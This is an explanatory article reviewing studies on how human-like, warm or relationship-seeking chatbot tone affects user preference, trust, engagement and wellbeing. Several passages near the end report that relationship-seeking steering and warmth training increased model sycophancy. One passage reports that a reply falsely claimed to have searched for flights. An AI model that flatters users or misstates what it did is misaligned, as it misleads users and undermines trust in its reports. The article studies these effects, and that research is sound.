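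Texts with high HumT scores contain more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language. Texts with low scores contain more long words, numbers and analytical wording. To test HumT, four students labelled 60 model replies and 60 passages from the web as human-like or not. Their labels agreed well (a kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the texts they called human-like had higher HumT scores. But the students already knew the project, so this is only modest evidence that HumT matches what ordinary users perceive.

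HumT scores for model replies also correlated at .87 with scores for social closeness. Cheng and colleagues measured closeness in the same way, by comparing openings such as "My friend said" with "The stranger said". A high HumT score therefore means roughly that a reply sounds like someone the user knows. It doesn't cover other ways of seeming human, such as following a conversation well.

### Preferred replies sound slightly less human

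Developers collect datasets of paired replies to the same prompt, with a record of which reply a judge preferred. Cheng and colleagues scored the replies in five of these datasets, and in all five the preferred replies had a lower average HumT score.

| Dataset | Who chose between replies | Preferred replies compared with rejected ones |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | 4% less human-like |
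| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users, voting on comments by people | 2% less |
| LMSys Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a site for comparing chatbots | 1% less |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 1% less |
| HH-RLHF | Paid annotators | 1% less |

The percentages come from undoing the logarithm. In PRISM, the average score was about 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for rejected ones, which correspond to ratios of 1.04 and 1.08. The first is 4 percent lower than the second. (The paper's text swaps the two averages, but its charts show the preferred replies scoring lower.)

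These differences are small, and only three of the datasets record people choosing between chatbots' replies, but the direction was consistent. In PRISM, preferred replies were less human-like in conversations about religion, elections, careers and even relationships. The exception was greetings, where preferred replies were 3 percent more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant. Preferences did not differ detectably by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

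The larger problem is that the paired replies often came from different models and differed in much more than tone. In one pair, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected reply, from an early Llama model, began with a cheerful promise to help, while the preferred one, from Claude, began with the methods. In another pair, Falcon asked what the user meant and GPT-4 answered the question. People may have preferred better answers, which happened to come from models with a plainer style. Cheng and colleagues recognise that people may have been responding partly to quality and clarity.

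### Training a model to sound less human

A fairer comparison uses two versions of one model. Cheng and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and made the second version with DumT, a training method that lowers HumT. They selected 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score, then trained the model on them using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable.

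The new version's replies had a clearly lower average HumT score. Its result on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Part of that gain may reflect style. In one set of maths questions in the benchmark, the word "I" appears in 94 percent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that has learned to avoid "I" could choose correctly without doing any maths. The benchmark's chat questions reward the opposite style, and the new version did worse on them.

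Cheng and colleagues then asked 492 people in the United States to compare the two versions' replies to 500 prompts for which the new version's reply was clearly less human-like. They collected three judgments on each prompt. By majority vote, people preferred the less human-like reply for 40 percent of prompts and the original for 36 percent, and were undecided on the rest. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time if the two versions were equally popular.

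Among prompts with a clear winner, the plainer version won 53 percent, give or take 5 points. The test therefore suggests that a developer can remove much of the human tone without making replies noticeably less popular, though it doesn't establish that people prefer a less human tone.

### Tone or information?

Among participants who explained their choices, those who preferred the original called it friendly, engaging or less robotic. Those who preferred the plainer version mainly said that it was less wordy and got to the point, or that they disliked a machine pretending to have feelings. When a parent asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, the original reply began with condolences, and one participant objected that an AI can't feel sorry. Another complained of "bestie vibes" in an original reply that described a question about the blue sky as great.

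The first reason is *information density*, the amount of useful content in a given length of text. Pleasantries lower it because they add length but little useful content. When asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna, the original version used about 160 characters, more than half of the text that HumT covers, to restate the request and promise to help before it listed any flights.

Information density probably explains much of the preference for plain replies to factual questions, but not all of it. The two replies about the bereaved child gave similar advice, and the objection was to the apology. In other pairs, only one reply answered the question. When a user called abortion murder and asked for the chatbot's thoughts, the original said it wasn't a medical professional and asked what the user thought, while the plainer version outlined the debate. A preference for the plainer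 version there is weak evidence about tone. Comments were optional, so nobody can count how many choices each reason explains.

Researchers could test whether people dislike friendly openings for their padding or their tone by writing three replies with the same facts: a bare one, one with a friendly opening sentence, and one with an equally long impersonal opening. The problem would be padding if people disliked both longer replies equally, and tone if they disliked only the friendly one.

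A plainer tone also doesn't make a reply more honest. The less human-like reply about flights began with a claim to have searched for fares, which a language model can't do without a search tool.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

Another way to separate tone from content is to vary each independently. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* describes an experiment in which 115 people, mostly young adults, asked questions of a chatbot they knew was an AI. For 58 people, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Each person had 18 short exchanges and rated the chatbot after every two.

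The table gives the average rise on a seven-point scale when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust | Closeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Competence | No clear change | 2.31 | 0.41 | 3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No clear change | 0.27 | No clear change |

Competence made people trust the chatbot far more and feel somewhat closer to it, but did not clearly make it seem more human. Human-likeness is therefore not the only thing that can make people feel closer to a chatbot. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human and made people feel closer to it. This fits the idea that seeming human increases closeness, but warmth could also increase closeness directly.

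Nearly all of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Making a moderately warm chatbot as warm as possible did not reliably make it seem more human or more trustworthy. Only extra competence continued to bring gains above the medium level, raising trust by a further 0.34 points and usefulness by 0.45.

The researchers' instructions did not fully separate warmth from competence in users' perceptions. Users rated the more competent chatbot 0.86 points warmer, and the warmer one 0.40 points more competent. This may be a halo effect, or a helpful answer may come across as friendly. The researchers write that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating, but they found no significant interaction between the two traits for human-likeness.

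People in the warmth and competence group also rated the chatbot as more human when they asked about relationships or a healthy lifestyle than when they asked about biology or history (4.09 against 3.32), and they felt closer to it (2.51 against 1.68). Topic made no detectable difference to trust or usefulness. Even the higher closeness score is well below the middle of the scale, as might be expected after a few questions to a chatbot.

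### Small talk in six countries

Participants in that experiment had to complete all 18 exchanges, so it gives no evidence about whether warmth makes people talk more. A larger experiment in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* measured this. 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told them all that they were talking to a language model.

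The researchers varied the chatbot's design and its sociability. The version with the human-like design had a name, a human emoji, informal wording, and replies that varied in speed and length. Sociability included warmth, empathy, follow-up questions, and adapting to the user's style. Each change alone raised the rating of how human the chatbot seemed by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and both together raised it by 0.39.

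With both sets, people sent more messages than with the plainest version (d = 0.25). Message count is a behavioural measure of engagement, but the sociable chatbot asked follow-up questions and wrote more, so users had more to answer. The conversations also lasted only four to five minutes, so people who sent more messages were writing more often, not choosing to stay longer.

Trust did not change. Participants received 100 points that were worth money and could send some to the chatbot, which got triple the amount and decided how much to return. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of d = 0.2 or more. The human-like features did not make GPT-4o seem more competent or intelligent, so this result fits the previous experiment, where trust depended mostly on competence.

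The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like features made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the design features alone had the opposite effect. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

People's stated preferences are consistent with the message counts. In an earlier part of the project, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o, and 76 percent then said they would prefer a more human-like AI. They may have been imagining a chatbot whose conversation flows better rather than one that says "I" more often, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the preference datasets.

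### A month with a relationship-seeking model

A few minutes of small talk can't show whether the appeal lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults assigned to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship through humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user.

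They controlled this with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it processes text. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the behaviour, and multiplying it by a negative number reverses it. They used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (intensely personal). In a separate test, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking at higher settings, on a scale that included how human-like it seemed.

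Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but not more helpful. Ratings were highest at the moderate setting, +0.5, and lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel with robots that look almost human. Users might also find too much familiarity tiresome.

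The advantage shrank over repeated sessions. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions were rated about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions then fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. Over the next 19 sessions, these changes narrowed the gap by 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7 points, leaving about 4.

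Other measures of attachment did not fall as liking did. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that that week's conversations had ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month for everyone, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, their sense that the model understood them declined. By the end, those who had used a relationship-seeking version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

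Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", in which people seek out something that they enjoy less and less. They classified 23 percent of users as wanting the model more while liking it less, but about a quarter of users would fit that description if liking and wanting each drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra such person for every 23 users, though the evidence for the difference is not strong (p = .025 in a one-sided test).

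The behavioural evidence is also mixed. At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did, most often with the moderately relationship-seeking version. But many also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ reliably overall.

People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version of the model, but a month of these conversations did not improve their emotional health or social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a benefit larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. The participants were members of the general public, so the result could differ for people who are very lonely.

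Turning up the vector also increased the model's *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 to 89 percent as the researchers raised the vector's strength across a slightly wider range, from −1.5 to +1.5. Some of the initial appeal may therefore have come from the model agreeing with users. Training for warmth can have the same side effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports more sycophancy as well as lower reliability, even though the instructions for rewriting the training replies were to keep all facts the same.

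### Why the task matters

Human-like wording is easiest to justify in emotional support, because users come partly to have their feelings acknowledged. In a factual answer, such an acknowledgement delays the facts. Small talk contains few facts to delay, so friendly wording does little harm there. This could explain why people favour plain replies to most prompts but may like a warm greeting.

Adolescents' ratings in *I am here for you* (2025) fit this account. They rated a chatbot with a relational style as more human-like than one with a transparent style (4.03 against 3.30), liked it more (4.39 against 3.78) and felt closer to it (3.62 against 2.83). They did not find it reliably more helpful, and the adults in the month-long study also found no gain in helpfulness.

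However, warmth doesn't always make people want to keep talking. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes a chatbot that could show its "thinking" before it replied. People found the chatbot warmer when it showed emotionally supportive thinking than when it showed none (4.71 against 4.01), but their desire to continue the conversation was not significantly higher (p = .10). In relationship advice, heavy-handed empathy made readers more likely to suspect that an AI had written it.

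Ratings may miss a benefit of empathy. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), people used three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. They often found the version without empathy more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more on average with the empathetic versions. Only 13 people took part, so the result does little more than justify a larger study.

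People's desire for AI companionship seems to depend on the topic of conversation as well as the model's manner. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a 28-day study of 981 people, found that daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that emotional conversations increased the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with political ones. But a month of emotional conversations also left people with marginally worse emotional health than a month of political ones, so wanting AI companionship was again a poor guide to whether the conversations helped.

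Differences in task can't explain every disagreement between these studies, since preferred replies in PRISM were less human-like even when the subject was relationships. How warm the model was to begin with probably matters too. The experiments with the largest benefits compared a warm chatbot with a deliberately cold one, while most replies in the preference datasets came from models that were already friendly. If appeal rises from cold to moderately warm and then levels off or falls, that would explain why it helps to add warmth to a formal model and to remove some from an effusive one.

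### Training on user preferences

Developers commonly train models on choices like those in the preference datasets, so the tone people choose can affect how models write. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that training on side-by-side comparisons makes replies less human-like. When they trained another copy of Llama on 500 preference pairs picked at random, without regard to HumT, its replies also became less human-like. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, warn that preferences from single conversations favour relationship-seeking models, which may explain why current models are so sociable.

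The two claims can both be right because they concern different kinds of feedback. Someone comparing two answers to a coding question can see which is needlessly wordy, but someone rating a whole conversation about a breakup has no plainer version to compare it with and may rate the model highly for being pleasant to talk to. HumT also measures tone, not sycophancy, so preference training could make a model's style plainer while making the content of its replies more flattering.

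Pooling results across tasks can hide what users want in each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of comparisons concern factual questions, where people choose the warmer reply 45 percent of the time, and 10 percent concern emotional problems, where they choose it 65 percent of the time. The warmer reply then wins 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 65 = 47 percent of all comparisons. A developer who looked only at that overall figure would make the model plainer everywhere, even in conversations about emotional problems, where most people preferred warmth.

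Models already vary their manner to some extent. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) reports that technical questions mostly drew language about the model's limits, while emotional ones drew empathetic replies. Developers can check whether this variation suits users by measuring preferences separately for each task. They would also need to check across cultures, as *Humanizing Machines* (2025) recommends. The latter paper also warns that human-like language raises expectations, so a single failure can anger users more than the same failure by a plainer system.

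The month-long study also gives a reason to ask people again later, because the engagement advantage of relationship-seeking models fell from 11 points after one day to 4 after four weeks. Later ratings would still not measure whether the model was good for people, since users grew sadder about parting from it without becoming any healthier. Some companies let users pick a warm or formal style, which avoids imposing one on everyone. But a month with a relationship-seeking model made people want more AI companionship, so the style they choose later may partly reflect the one they started with.
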